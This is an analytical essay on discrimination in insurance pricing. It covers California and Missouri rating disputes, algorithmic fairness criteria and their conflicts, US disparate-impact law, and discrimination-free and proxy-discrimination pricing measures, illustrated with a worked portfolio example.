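The duty to accept everyone closes the gap that Hoffman found in the Massachusetts law. It also makes adverse selection worse, because people can wait until they are ill to buy insurance. Washington State tried both rules in the 1990s without requiring people to have insurance, and by 1999, 17 of its 19 private insurers had left the market, as the Supreme Court recounted in *King v. Burwell* (2015). The Affordable Care Act added subsidies and a penalty for going uninsured, though Congress later cut the penalty to zero. The Act also moves money from insurers with healthier customers to insurers with sicker ones. Regulators calculate these payments by estimating how much each customer is likely to cost. A country can therefore ban a factor from premiums and still use it to compensate insurers.

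Solidarity is harder to justify in car insurance, even where that insurance is compulsory, because drivers have more control over accidents than patients have over cancer.

### Current disputes in California and Missouri

Forbidden factors differ from place to place. Barry and Charpentier's list for Europe is religious belief, sexual orientation, trade union membership, ethnicity, medical status, criminal convictions, biometric data, genetic information and gender, though life insurers in many European countries still ask about health. California's car insurance rules forbid rating factors based on race, language, color, religion, national origin, ancestry, age, political affiliation or sexual orientation. These rules come from Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988. It requires insurers to give the most weight to a driver's safety record, then to annual mileage, and then to years of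 driving experience. The elected insurance commissioner may allow other factors that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss. Proposition 103 also made insurers subject to the state's civil rights laws.

In 1994 Insurance Commissioner John Garamendi issued an interim regulation that banned pricing by marital status, age and gender because drivers could not control them. Commissioner Chuck Quackenbush allowed marital status again two years later, but in 2005 the legislature added it to the characteristics protected by the state's main civil rights law. Unmarried drivers sued in 2022, alleging that they paid about $56 to $100 more than married drivers because of their marital status. The gap can be larger, and Consumer Watchdog's *Court Upholds Lara's Endorsement Of Insurer Discrimination* cites an April 2025 test in which GEICO quoted a 50-year-old with a clean record $331.40 for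 six months if single and $250.40 if married.

In *Ison v. Lara* (2026), the California Court of Appeal upheld the regulation on July 16 by two votes to one. The drivers did not dispute that marital status predicts losses. The majority relied on a clause in the civil rights law under which that law gives nobody a right that another law limits, and it treated the 1996 regulation as one of those other laws. The majority did not decide whether good statistics could justify charging unmarried people more.

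Presiding Justice Alison Tucher did answer that question in dissent, finding nothing in the civil rights law that would excuse discrimination on a listed ground because it had actuarial support. In a 1985 case about discounts for women at a car wash and a nightclub, the state's supreme court ruled against the club's Ladies' Night even though it was the highest-grossing night of the week. Tucher took this to mean that a business can't defend a price difference between protected groups by showing that it makes economic sense. If other courts adopt this reading, an insurer in California would need a public policy as well as data to justify such a difference.

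Two months after winning the case, Commissioner Ricardo Lara proposed to ban the use of marital status in auto rates anyway. He said that rates should reflect driving risk and that marital status is a personal matter unrelated to how people drive, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). The California Department of Insurance's *2026 Press Releases* include the September 16 proposal but, as of December 4, no announcement that the department had adopted it. Insurers can keep using marital status until the department adopts the ban. Only a handful of states, including Massachusetts and Hawaii, forbid its use, according to a Los Angeles Times article that Consumer Watchdog reposted.

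Lara's statement is a claim about causes. Insurers cite research in which unmarried drivers have more collisions and a higher risk of injury, as NBC Palm Springs reported in *If You're Single, Auto Insurers Can Legally Charge You More* (2026), so marital status is related to risk. Consumer Watchdog's William Pletcher makes the point better by saying that a widow does not become a more dangerous driver when her spouse dies. Marriage may be associated with a settled way of life that the widow still has, in which case the insurer is charging her for a change that didn't affect her risk. Garamendi's objection in 1994 was about control, so it would stand even if marriage did make people drive more carefully. It is a little strained, however, because marriage, unlike age, is something people choose.

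California's earlier ban on using gender to set car insurance rates took effect in January 2019. The California Department of Insurance, in *Commissioner issues regulations prohibiting gender discrimination in automobile insurance rates* (2019), defended it by arguing that rates should depend on factors within a driver's control. Consumer Watchdog also reports that tests by the Consumer Federation of America had found that GEICO almost always treated women as the higher risk, while State Farm almost never did. Two companies can have different customers and models, so this doesn't prove that either was wrong, but it does weaken the idea that insurers had simply discovered a fact about women.

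Missouri officials want to stop car insurers from surcharging drivers for accidents that were not their fault, and to require actuarial justification for all rates by 2028, as Romero (2026) reports in *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul*. This was still a proposal when Romero described it on November 20. The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Rate Increases* already treated rate increases for such claims as a form of unfair discrimination. A driver who was hit last year may well be more likely to have a claim next year, perhaps because of a busy route to work. The ban would protect that driver from a higher price even if statistics supported one, although insurers would still have to justify their other rates statistically.

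### Who pays for a ban

Insurers object that money saved by one group must come from another. The portfolio shows how. If the law forbids pricing by group, the insurer falls back on the area prices:

| Group and area | Drivers | Expected claims | Area price | Paid above or below cost, per driver |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a, area 1 | 400 | 400 | 440 | +40 |
| a, area 2 | 100 | 600 | 760 | +160 |
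| b, area 1 | 100 | 600 | 440 | −160 |
| b, area 2 | 400 | 800 | 760 | −40 |

Group a pays $32,000 more in total than it costs to insure, and group b pays $32,000 less. The trade association APCIA made a similar complaint when California considered limiting the discounts insurers give to people in certain occupations. It warned that the rules would eliminate discounts for car insurance customers and also put pressure on homeowners' rates.

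Stevens answered this in *Manhart* by pointing out that when an employer insures a group, the better risks always subsidize the poorer ones. Unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married workers' surviving spouses, healthy workers help pay for the medical care of sick ones, and nobody considers this inherently unfair. One can add that the size of the subsidy depends on what the prices are compared with, and that an insurer that had never recorded each customer's group would see no subsidy in the area prices.

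The second answer does not fit the portfolio, where the insurer knows the costs and the ban takes 160 dollars from each driver from group a in area 2. A better defense is that the transfer exists but equal treatment by race or sex justifies it, as people already accept when an employer has to hire without regard to either. The ban may still take money from the wrong people, because it ignores income. A driver from group a in area 2 may be poorer than many of the drivers who gain. A ban also does not always help the group that lawmakers had in mind. Before the European ruling, women tended to pay more than men for the same annuity but less for life insurance and, when young, for car insurance, so equal prices helped them in the first market and cost them money in the other two.

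Existing prices sometimes favor people who are better off. Consumer Watchdog reports in *California Moves to Curtail Job and Education-Based Auto Insurance Discrimination* that the state's insurance department investigated discounts for occupation and education in 2019 and found that premiums were as much as 25% higher for drivers with less education in poorer ZIP codes. If insurers had to spread the cost of those discounts over everyone, the people who paid more would mostly be able to afford it.

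### What remains after a factor is gone

When a factor is banned, other factors may still carry much of the same information. Barry and Charpentier write that after lawmakers prohibited pricing by race, insurers and other financial institutions drew boundaries around areas according to the race of the people who lived there. A permitted factor can also stand in for a banned one without any intent to evade the law. California forbids car insurers to use age but requires them to use years of driving experience, and 20-year-olds generally have few.

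More data makes such substitutes easier to find. The California Department of Insurance warned in 2022 that the potential for proxy discrimination had "grown dramatically" with the spread of complex algorithms. A dozen facts may each be only weakly related to a person's race or sex, but a model that combines them may identify it quite reliably, even if nobody at the company is looking for it.

In the portfolio, area alone is enough to keep a gap between the groups' premiums after the ban on group. The insurer charges group a drivers 504 dollars on average and group b drivers 696. Differences in risk between the areas account for 120 dollars of the 192-dollar gap. The other 72 dollars arise because drivers in area 2 are more likely to belong to group b, so area partly stands in for group.

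## The case for comparing results between groups

The portfolio's two groups still paid 504 and 696 dollars on average when the insurer could not use group membership to set prices. Some critics conclude that regulators should check a pricing model's results for each group as well as its inputs. Machine-learning researchers have proposed several tests for this, but the tests conflict, and which ones an insurer can pass depends largely on whether the groups have the same average claims.

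### Four ways to compare groups

Researchers devised most of these tests for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a released prisoner will reoffend. Prices and claims are amounts of money, so each test needs some adjustment. In the formulas below, P is the price a driver pays, Y is again the driver's claims, and D is again the driver's group.

Demographic parity takes no account of risk. A parole board satisfies it by releasing the same share of each group. For an insurer, the strong form requires prices to have the same distribution in every group, and the weak form requires only equal averages:

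E[P | D = a] = E[P | D = b]

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) uses the weak form, with community rating in Irish private health insurance as its example. A flat price satisfies both forms, but an insurer can satisfy the weak form and still charge more in area 2. If it charges group a 560 dollars in area 1 and 760 in area 2, and charges group b 440 and 640, each group pays 600 on average. However, the insurer has to openly set prices by group, and a group a driver in area 2 pays 760 dollars while a group b driver in area 1 pays 440, even if each costs the insurer 600.

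Conditional demographic parity makes the same comparison among people who are alike on a list of allowed factors, written here as L:

E[P | L = l, D = a] = E[P | L = l, D = b]

If the list of allowed factors is empty, this is ordinary demographic parity. If the list includes every rating factor, any price that doesn't use group will pass, because people with the same factors pay the same. The area price therefore passes if area is on the list and fails by 192 dollars if it isn't. Boonen and colleagues say that an allowed factor must capture real differences in expected cost and must not act as a proxy for a protected attribute. Area meets the first condition but not the second, because it also indicates a driver's likely group. Many real rating factors probably have the same problem.

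Separation compares people who had the same actual outcome. Among released prisoners who went on to reoffend, the average risk score should be the same in each group, and likewise among those who did not. For an insurer the outcome is the year's claims:

E[P | Y = y, D = a] = E[P | Y = y, D = b]

Calibration within groups starts from the price and looks at the claims that follow. If a parole model gives some prisoners a 30% risk of reoffending, about 30% of them should reoffend in each group. Drivers who pay 800 dollars should cost 800 on average, whichever group they belong to:

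E[Y | P = p, D = a] = E[Y | P = p, D = b] = p

Sufficiency, in its weaker form, drops the last part and requires only that the two groups cost the same at each price.

### Why separation fits insurance badly

Suppose again that each accident costs 3,000 dollars and nobody has more than one a year. The insurer then expects 200 of the 1,000 drivers to have an accident and the other 800 to make no claim. Many of those 800 are no safer than the drivers who crash.

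Best-estimate prices equal each driver's exact expected cost. Under these prices, drivers without a claim pay an average of about 438 dollars in group a and 757 in group b, while drivers with a claim pay about 455 and 768. Comparing people with the same outcome leaves almost the whole 320-dollar gap in place because a single year's outcome is weak evidence of a driver's risk. Real claims also vary in size, so an insurer would have to combine claims of different amounts to find enough people to compare.

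Baumann and Loi, in an article reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also object to separation on moral grounds. People buy insurance so that the cost of an accident won't fall only on whoever happens to have it. It would therefore be odd to judge the fairness of their premiums by grouping them by whether they had one. An accident can justify a higher price next year, but only as evidence about the driver's future risk.

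It would make more sense to compare people with the same expected cost. In the portfolio, only drivers with an expected cost of 600 dollars appear in both groups. Best-estimate prices are 600 dollars for all of them and pass this test, while area prices are 760 in group a and 440 in group b and fail. But nobody can observe a real driver's expected cost. Boonen and colleagues describe their version of separation as comparing people with the same expected cost, but their formula uses actual claims, which is a very different comparison in insurance.

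### Why calibration and equal averages conflict

Suppose an insurer's prices are calibrated within groups. For each group d:

1. At every price p, E[Y | P = p, D = d] = p.
2. Averaging over the prices that group d pays, E[Y | D = d] = E[P | D = d].

So each group's average price equals its average claims, and the average prices can match only if the average claims do. The proof makes no assumption about how the insurer sets its prices, so this holds whatever algorithm or data the insurer uses.

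Sufficiency only partly avoids the conflict, because it is still incompatible with the strong form of demographic parity when the groups' average claims differ. If prices have the same distribution in both groups, and each price corresponds to the same average claims in both, then the groups' overall average claims must be equal.

| Tariff | Average price, group a | Average price, group b | Gap | Loss ratio, group a | Loss ratio, group b |
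|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best-estimate price | 440 | 760 | 320 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Area price | 504 | 696 | 192 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| Flat price | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.27 |

The best-estimate price is calibrated within groups, but group b pays 320 dollars more on average. The flat price removes that gap, but group a then gets back 73 cents in claims for every dollar it pays, while group b gets back 1.27 dollars. The area price is neither calibrated within groups nor equal on average between them. Among drivers who pay 440 dollars, those in group a cost 400 dollars and those in group b cost 600. The usual legal compromise, in which the insurer leaves out the protected attribute, can therefore disappoint both people who want calibration and people who want equal average prices.

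In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan note the same conflict for yes-or-no outcomes, but their main theorem is about calibration and separation. The theorem grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

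Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the model predicts everyone's outcome perfectly or the outcome is equally common in both groups. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and that the same is true of people who do not have it. A score can come close to meeting all three only if the situation is close to one of those two cases.

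Their proof also works in the portfolio. On the assumption of one 3,000-dollar accident at most, 11 in 75 drivers in group a have an accident, and 19 in 75 in group b. Let u be the average price paid by drivers who will have no accident and v the average price paid by those who will. Separation makes u and v the same in both groups, while calibration fixes the groups' average prices at 440 and 760. So:

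(64/75)u + (11/75)v = 440

(56/75)u + (19/75)v = 760

The only solution is u = 0 and v = 3,000. The insurer would have to know in advance who would crash and charge those drivers the full cost of their accidents. That would meet every condition but would no longer be insurance. If accidents were equally common in the two groups, the two equations would be identical, and a flat price would be one of many solutions.

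Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) reaches a similar result for models that give a yes-or-no answer. Suppose an insurer flags the drivers it expects to have an accident. Let r be the share of a group that has one, t the share of flagged drivers who do, and m the share of accidents that the flags miss. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of accident-free drivers whom the insurer flags, is then

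false alarm rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − t)/t × (1 − m)

If the flags are equally reliable in both groups and miss the same share of accidents, t and m are equal, but r differs. With the portfolio's accident rates, group b's false alarm rate would be almost twice group a's. The false alarm rates can match only if accidents are equally common in both groups, if the insurer never flags a driver wrongly, or if it flags nobody who will have an accident, in which case the flags would be useless.

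Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately do not recommend which condition to give up, and they point out that the same conflict would arise if people, not algorithms, made the predictions. The choice is easier in insurance than in the courts, because there is little reason to want separation in insurance. The simpler conflict between calibration and equal average prices is harder to dismiss, because people have serious reasons for wanting each.

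### When past injustice shapes the claims

Calibration is measured against recorded claims, whatever caused them. If past discrimination raised one group's claims, a model can charge that group for the increase and still be perfectly calibrated. This is the best argument for comparing the prices that different groups pay.

Home insurance is a plausible example. Mortgage lenders generally require it, so, as a 1992 appeals court ruling put it, "no insurance, no loan; no loan, no house". Pallmeyer (2024), in *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Todman*, quotes this line and a 1968 presidential panel's warning that inner cities could not rebuild without insurance. Insurers who refused to cover Black neighborhoods may therefore have contributed to the neglect that later made houses there expensive to insure. If so, residents would pay higher premiums because of those refusals,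 even if an insurer today estimated costs accurately and without prejudice.

Suppose group b drivers in the portfolio cost 200 dollars more within each area because the city has neglected the roads they use for decades. Under the best-estimate price, each of them pays the extra 200 dollars, and the loss ratios of 1.00 in both groups give no sign of a problem.

The recorded outcome may also be a poor measure of what people care about. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a healthcare algorithm that used spending to measure how much care patients needed. It favored white patients over Black patients, so fewer Black patients received support. Insurers are less prone to this mistake because claims are what they have to pay. But a driver who pays for a small repair without telling the insurer will look safer than an equally risky driver who files a claim.

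In a court brief posted by the law firm Cohen Milstein, civil-rights groups make a different argument for examining results. They say that insurers weigh many factors that have nothing to do with risk, and that these can cause unjustified racial disparities. Someone who believes in cost-based prices should welcome a check for such disparities, but loss ratios would usually be a better check than average prices, because a group that pays more than its expected cost will tend to have a lower loss ratio.

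The argument from past injustice is strong, but it doesn't show that average prices should be equal. Demographic parity would remove the whole $320 gap whether it came from neglected roads, longer commutes or more reckless driving. It would also raise premiums for other policyholders, most of whom had no part in the injustice, and it wouldn't repair the roads. A large gap is a good reason to look for its cause, and sometimes a reason to change the price, but the gap alone doesn't show what caused it or whether the price should change.

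### Baumann and Loi's case against parity

Baumann and Loi start from the purpose of private insurance. They distinguish three kinds of solidarity. In chance solidarity, people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck. In risk solidarity, low-risk people subsidize high-risk people. Income solidarity favors people with little money. Every insurance pool provides chance solidarity, and they assume that private insurers have no duty to provide the other two. If groups have different average risks, equal average premiums require risk solidarity, so on this assumption parity is the wrong test.

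They also argue from Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike, which here means charging people with the same risk the same price. In the portfolio, each group has 100 drivers who cost 600 dollars. If all 200 pay the same price, the groups' average prices can match only if the 400-dollar drivers in group a pay as much as the 800-dollar drivers in group b. The insurer could still charge the 600-dollar drivers a different price, but it would have no good reason to, so in practice it would charge everyone the same.

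Baumann and Loi think adverse selection would prevent a private insurer acting alone from charging everyone a flat price, so the state would have to make people buy insurance at that price. They accept that the state can sometimes do this, most obviously for health care, but not for every kind of insurance.

This argument is convincing for optional cover, such as theft insurance, but less so for compulsory car insurance, where low-risk drivers can't opt out and a regulator could bind every insurer to the same rule. Baumann and Loi also openly assume that private insurers owe their customers no risk solidarity, and much of their opponents' disagreement is with that assumption. The argument is also weaker against conditional demographic parity, which lets prices differ on allowed factors.

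Baumann and Loi recommend sufficiency in place of parity. Pricing violates sufficiency if, for example, women and men both pay 800 dollars a year but the men's expected claims are twice as high, because the women then get half as much insurance for their money. Insurers can look for such differences in their records of what each customer paid and claimed. If they find none, they may have too little data to detect them.

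In the portfolio, an insurer that ignored area and charged all drivers in group a 440 dollars and all drivers in group b 760 dollars would satisfy sufficiency, and even the stricter requirement of calibration. If the groups were races, this would be open racial pricing of the kind that Massachusetts banned for life insurance in 1884. The area price, which never uses group, would fail sufficiency. An insurer bound only by sufficiency would therefore have a reason to bring back the protected attribute, unless it could find a factor such as mileage that explained the difference. Sufficiency is a good way to detect certain kinds of mispricing, but it can't replace a decision about which factors insurers may use.

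### Disparate-impact law

US lawyers distinguish between disparate treatment, in which a business treats people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice unjustifiably harms a protected group. A disparate impact claim does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. Xin and Huang (2024) explain in *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing* that disparate impact originated in American employment law and that the European Union and Australia have a similar concept called indirect discrimination.

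In insurance, the main federal dispute is over homeowners' policies. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in housing, and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has long interpreted it to cover homeowners' insurance. A 2013 HUD rule sets out three steps for disparate-impact claims. Suppose the portfolio's policies covered houses instead of cars. A claimant would first show that pricing by area has a disparate impact, perhaps by pointing to the $192 gap it leaves between the groups. The insurer would then have to show that area pricing serves a legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest, such as matching prices to costs. The claimant could still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would serve the same interest. This method might be a more direct measure of risk, or a discrimination-free price, which includes area's own effect on claims but not what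 area reveals about a policyholder's group.

The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, by five votes to four, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. Under the limits it set, a claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the claimant shows that the challenged practice caused the disparity (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The law therefore does not require demographic parity. It is closer to conditional demographic parity, except that the two sides argue about which factors are acceptable after someone has found a gap, rather than agreeing on them beforehand.

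Insurers say that even this is too much. A sentence from the 1992 appeals ruling, quoted in Pallmeyer's opinion, could sum up their position: "Risk discrimination is not race discrimination". The head of NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, accused HUD of turning a system for transferring risk into "an agent of political policymaking". But under the three-step test, insurers can defend a price by showing that it reflects risk. Their stronger complaint is that they might have to do so in court, factor by factor, after state regulators have approved their rates.

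They also rely on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which prevents general federal laws from overriding state insurance regulation. Appeals courts have disagreed about what this means for the Fair Housing Act. In 1984 one court held that the Fair Housing Act did not cover insurers. Another ruled in 2008 that a disparate-impact claim would interfere with Missouri's insurance regulation. In 2010 a third accepted such claims in principle, but the claim before it failed after the Texas Supreme Court confirmed that state law allowed the insurer's practice. Xin and Huang quote a 2009 observation that no court had applied the disparate-impact standard to insurance rates, and they describe the legal question as still unresolved.

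HUD refused in 2013 to exempt risk-based pricing from its disparate impact rule, and insurers' associations challenged it in two federal courts. In 2014, a court in Chicago told HUD to explain its refusal more fully. HUD adopted a different rule in 2020, but a Massachusetts court suspended it before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023. That September, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court rules in favor of HUD in disparate impact rule case* (2023) reported that HUD had defeated NAMIC in Washington. In March 2024, Judge Pallmeyer found HUD's new explanation "thorough and well-reasoned" and ruled against the insurers in the Chicago case. NAMIC appealed the Washington decision, and an appeals court heard the case in November 2024. Two months later, HUD asked the court to pause the case because the department's new leadership might reconsider the rule, according to Law360's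 *National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies v. HUD, et al*.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate-impact rule and leave the question to the courts. The proposal was not yet final in August, when HUD proposed similar changes to its regulations for organizations that receive federal money. HUD argued in the August notice that disparate-impact liability pushes those organizations to balance results by race, which the Constitution generally forbids.

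The three-step test does not require the two groups' average prices to be equal. An insurer can meet it by justifying its factors or finding better ones. HUD's argument is more persuasive as a warning that companies might equalize the averages anyway to avoid being sued, for example by charging the 560, 760, 440 and 640 dollars described earlier.

Deleting the rule would not repeal the Fair Housing Act or overturn the 2015 decision. HUD says its proposal changes nobody's rights or obligations. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which opposes the proposal, agrees that the Act would stay the same and adds that HUD would still have a duty to enforce it. Homeowners could still bring disparate-impact claims, but without a federal rule setting out the steps, and probably with little help from the federal government. The Education Department had already dropped its own disparate-impact standard in July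 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil-rights protections, including those in housing, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

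## The case for removing only the proxy effect

When the insurer stops pricing by group, it charges drivers in area 2 $320 more than drivers in area 1. Living in area 2 adds only $200 to anyone's expected claims. The other $120 arises because most people in area 2 belong to group b, which costs more to insure in either area. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) proposed a formula that removes the $120 and keeps the $200. Under the usual legal rule, insurers only have to leave out the protected attribute. The formula goes further than that, but it doesn't require equal average prices between groups.

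### Three prices for the same driver

The formula starts from the best-estimate price, which uses both the rating factors and the protected attribute:

μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d]

In the portfolio, this is 400 or 600 dollars for group a, depending on the area, and 600 or 800 for group b.

An insurer that leaves out D charges the unawareness price, E[Y | X = x], which earlier sections called the area price. It is a weighted average of the best estimates:

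μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(D = d | X = x), summed over the groups d

The weights are each group's share of the people with those rating factors. In area 1 the price is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 = 440 dollars, and in area 2 it is 0.2 × 600 + 0.8 × 800 = 760 dollars. The price is higher in area 2 for two reasons. Both best estimates are 200 dollars higher, and 60 percentage points of the weight shift from group a to group b, which adds another 0.6 × 200 = 120 dollars.

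The discrimination-free price keeps the best estimates but uses the same weights for everyone:

μ*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(D = d)

The weights P* no longer depend on x. A natural choice, suggested by Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) in *Insurance Pricing*, is each group's share of the whole portfolio. Here each group's share is one half, so the price is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 600 = 500 dollars in area 1 and 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 800 = 700 dollars in area 2. Demographers make a similar adjustment when they compare two towns' death rates as if both had the same mix of ages.

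| Tariff | Area 1 | Area 2 | Average, group a | Average, group b | Gap | Loss ratio, a | Loss ratio, b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unawareness price | 440 | 760 | 504 | 696 | 192 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| Discrimination-free price | 500 | 700 | 540 | 660 | 120 | 0.81 | 1.15 |

The insurer still collects 600,000 dollars. The gap between the groups' average prices falls from 192 to 120 dollars. The remaining gap exists because group b drivers are more likely to live in the area with higher claims. The loss ratios move further apart, so anyone who wants each group to pay for its own claims will like this tariff less than the unawareness price.

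Under the discrimination-free price, every driver in group a pays 100 dollars more than their expected cost, and every driver in group b pays 100 dollars less. Under the unawareness price, group a drivers overpay by 40 or 160 dollars, depending on their area. The discrimination-free price transfers more money in total, 50,000 dollars instead of 32,000, but spreads the transfer evenly across drivers. It charges drivers for the full effect of area and not for group, which is arguably what a ban on pricing by group should have achieved.

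However, the formula doesn't help everyone in group b. It changes prices by area, so the 100 group b drivers in area 1 pay 60 dollars more than before, and the 100 group a drivers in area 2 pay 60 dollars less.

### What makes a factor a proxy

*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) defines proxy discrimination by comparing pairs of insurers. Both insurers in a pair have the same expected claims for each combination of rating factors and group, the same share of customers in each group, and the same share with each set of rating factors. They differ only in how the groups are spread across the rating factors. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if, for every such pair, it gives the same price for the same rating factors at both insurers.

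The unawareness price fails this test. Suppose a second insurer also has 1,000 drivers, but with 250 from each group in each area. Its unawareness prices are 500 dollars in area 1 and 700 in area 2. A driver in area 2 would pay 760 dollars at the first company and 700 at the second, although area has the same effect on claims at both. The driver would pay the extra 60 dollars only because the first company's customers in area 2 are mostly from group b. The discrimination-free prices are 500 and 700 dollars at both companies.

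This definition does not depend on anyone's intentions, and it avoids labeling whole factors as proxies. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of smoking, which may be correlated with sex but also affects health. An insurer that dropped smoking as a factor to avoid the correlation would lose a good predictor.

The unawareness price differs from the discrimination-free price only if the rating factors reveal something about the protected attribute and the attribute still helps to predict average claims once the insurer knows those factors. If mileage data explained the whole gap in average claims between the groups within each area, for example, the best-estimate, unawareness and discrimination-free prices would be identical, even if the data made it easy to guess a driver's group.

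Removing the proxy effect makes prices less accurate. In the portfolio, the average squared gap between price and expected claims rises from 6,400 to 10,000. Lindholm and colleagues also simulate health insurance in which women between 20 and 40 have extra costs because of pregnancy, and the women are on average ten years younger than the men. The average squared error against actual claims is 100 for the best-estimate price, 197 for the unawareness price and 218 for the discrimination-free price. Most of the increase in error therefore comes from dropping sex, which the law may require anyway. Stopping age from standing in for sex adds only 21.

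### Why equal average prices are a different goal

A price free of proxy discrimination does not necessarily bring the groups' average prices closer together. It did in the portfolio only because group b tends to live in the more expensive area. Suppose instead that 400 of the 500 group b drivers live in area 1 and 400 of the 500 group a drivers live in area 2, with the same expected costs as before.

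The unawareness prices are now 560 dollars in area 1 and 640 in area 2. Group a pays 624 dollars on average and group b pays 576, a gap of 48. The discrimination-free prices are still 500 and 700, so the averages become 660 and 540, and the gap widens to 120. The proxy effect had been offsetting part of the price difference between the areas. Removing it lowers group b's average price relative to group a's by 72 dollars, as it did in the original portfolio, but this time group b was already paying less.

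Equal prices don't rule out proxy discrimination either. Lindholm and colleagues prove this with two rating factors, X₁ and X₂, and a protected attribute D. All three are normally distributed around zero and positively correlated with one another. Expected claims are 2X₁ − 3D, so X₂ has no effect of its own. An insurer that can't use D will still find X₂ useful, because X₁ and X₂ together give a best guess for D of (X₁ + X₂)/3. The unawareness price is therefore

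2X₁ − 3 × (X₁ + X₂)/3 = X₁ − X₂

This price is independent of D, so it satisfies the strong form of demographic parity. But it depends on X₂ only because X₂ helps predict D. The discrimination-free price is 2X₁, which does not depend on X₂ but is correlated with D.

Lindholm and colleagues advise insurers not to aim for demographic parity, partly because each company's customers are different. Each company would have to adjust the same rating factors in its own way, and customers and regulators would find the results hard to understand. Some methods for reaching parity also change a customer's data or price according to the customer's group, which brings back the direct discrimination that the law forbids.

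### How large the effect is in real portfolios

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, offer separate measures for the two problems. Their measure of demographic unfairness, which they take from earlier work, is the share of the variation in prices that comes from differences between the groups' average prices:

UF = Var(E[P | D]) / Var(P)

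Their new measure, PD, is for proxy discrimination. An auditor takes the insurer's prices and finds the closest prices of the form

c + Σ v(d) × μ(x, d)

where c is a flat amount and the weights v(d) are the same for everyone, are not negative and add up to at most one. PD is the average squared distance between the two sets of prices, divided by the variance of the insurer's prices. The auditor doesn't need to know how the insurer's model works, only what it charges, but does need a good estimate of μ(x, d).

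In the original portfolio, the closest such prices to 440 and 760 are 500 and 700. Each price is off by 60 dollars, so PD = 60²/160² ≈ 0.14. UF is 96²/160² = 0.36. If the insurer switches to the discrimination-free price, the gap between the groups falls by 72 dollars and PD falls to zero. UF stays at 0.36 because the gap and the overall spread of prices shrink in the same proportion, so a regulator who looked only at UF would miss the smaller gap.

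PD can also miss proxying that dampens a factor's effect, although it catches proxying that exaggerates it. PD reasonably treats a flat price as free of proxy discrimination, so it also accepts any mixture of a flat price and a discrimination-free price. The prices of 560 and 640 in the rearranged portfolio are such a mixture, so PD is zero, although by the 2024 definition the insurer is using area as a clue to group. Lindholm and colleagues note that an auditor who knows the insurer charges the unawareness price could use a stricter version of PD, with no flat amount and weights that add up to exactly one.

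They applied the measures to car insurance data from a large multinational insurer that recorded its customers' ethnicity but did not use it for pricing. The data date from around the turn of the century and cover about 165,500 policy-years and 41,608 claims. To protect the insurer, the researchers replaced the names of the five ethnic groups with numbers. Group 1 made about 36 claims per 100 policy-years, while the other groups made between 23 and 26.

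| Price | Demographic unfairness (UF) | Proxy discrimination (PD) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best-estimate | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Unawareness | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.0533 | 0 |

A PD of 0.00277 means that proxying explains less than 0.3% of the variance in the unawareness prices. Variance is measured in squared units, so this percentage makes the effect sound smaller than it is. Taking the square root shows that the typical proxy effect is about 5% as large as the typical spread in prices. Lindholm and colleagues call the effect a small part of the overall variation but still consider it material after comparing it with deliberate distortions of the model.

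The effect was also strongest for drivers in group 1 aged around 20, and much weaker among older drivers. One rating factor, which the researchers disguised as "covariate 17", contributed more than any other. About 17% of group 1 fell into one of its five categories, compared with less than 2% of every other group, so being in that category was a strong clue to ethnicity. An insurer that checked only the portfolio-wide figure would have missed the drivers most affected.

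Even so, removing the proxy effect reduced UF by only about a sixth. Most of the ethnic difference in the unawareness prices came from the rating factors' own links with claims, so this correction will do little for people who object to that difference.

Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026) found a similar pattern in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, using data on about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017. They treated a low credit score as the protected attribute and measured the distance between the premiums of people with low and high scores, which is roughly how many dollars premiums would have to move for the two distributions to match. The distance was about 117 for the best-estimate price, 63 for the unawareness price and 50 for the discrimination-free price. Claims in the portfolio averaged about $190 a year.

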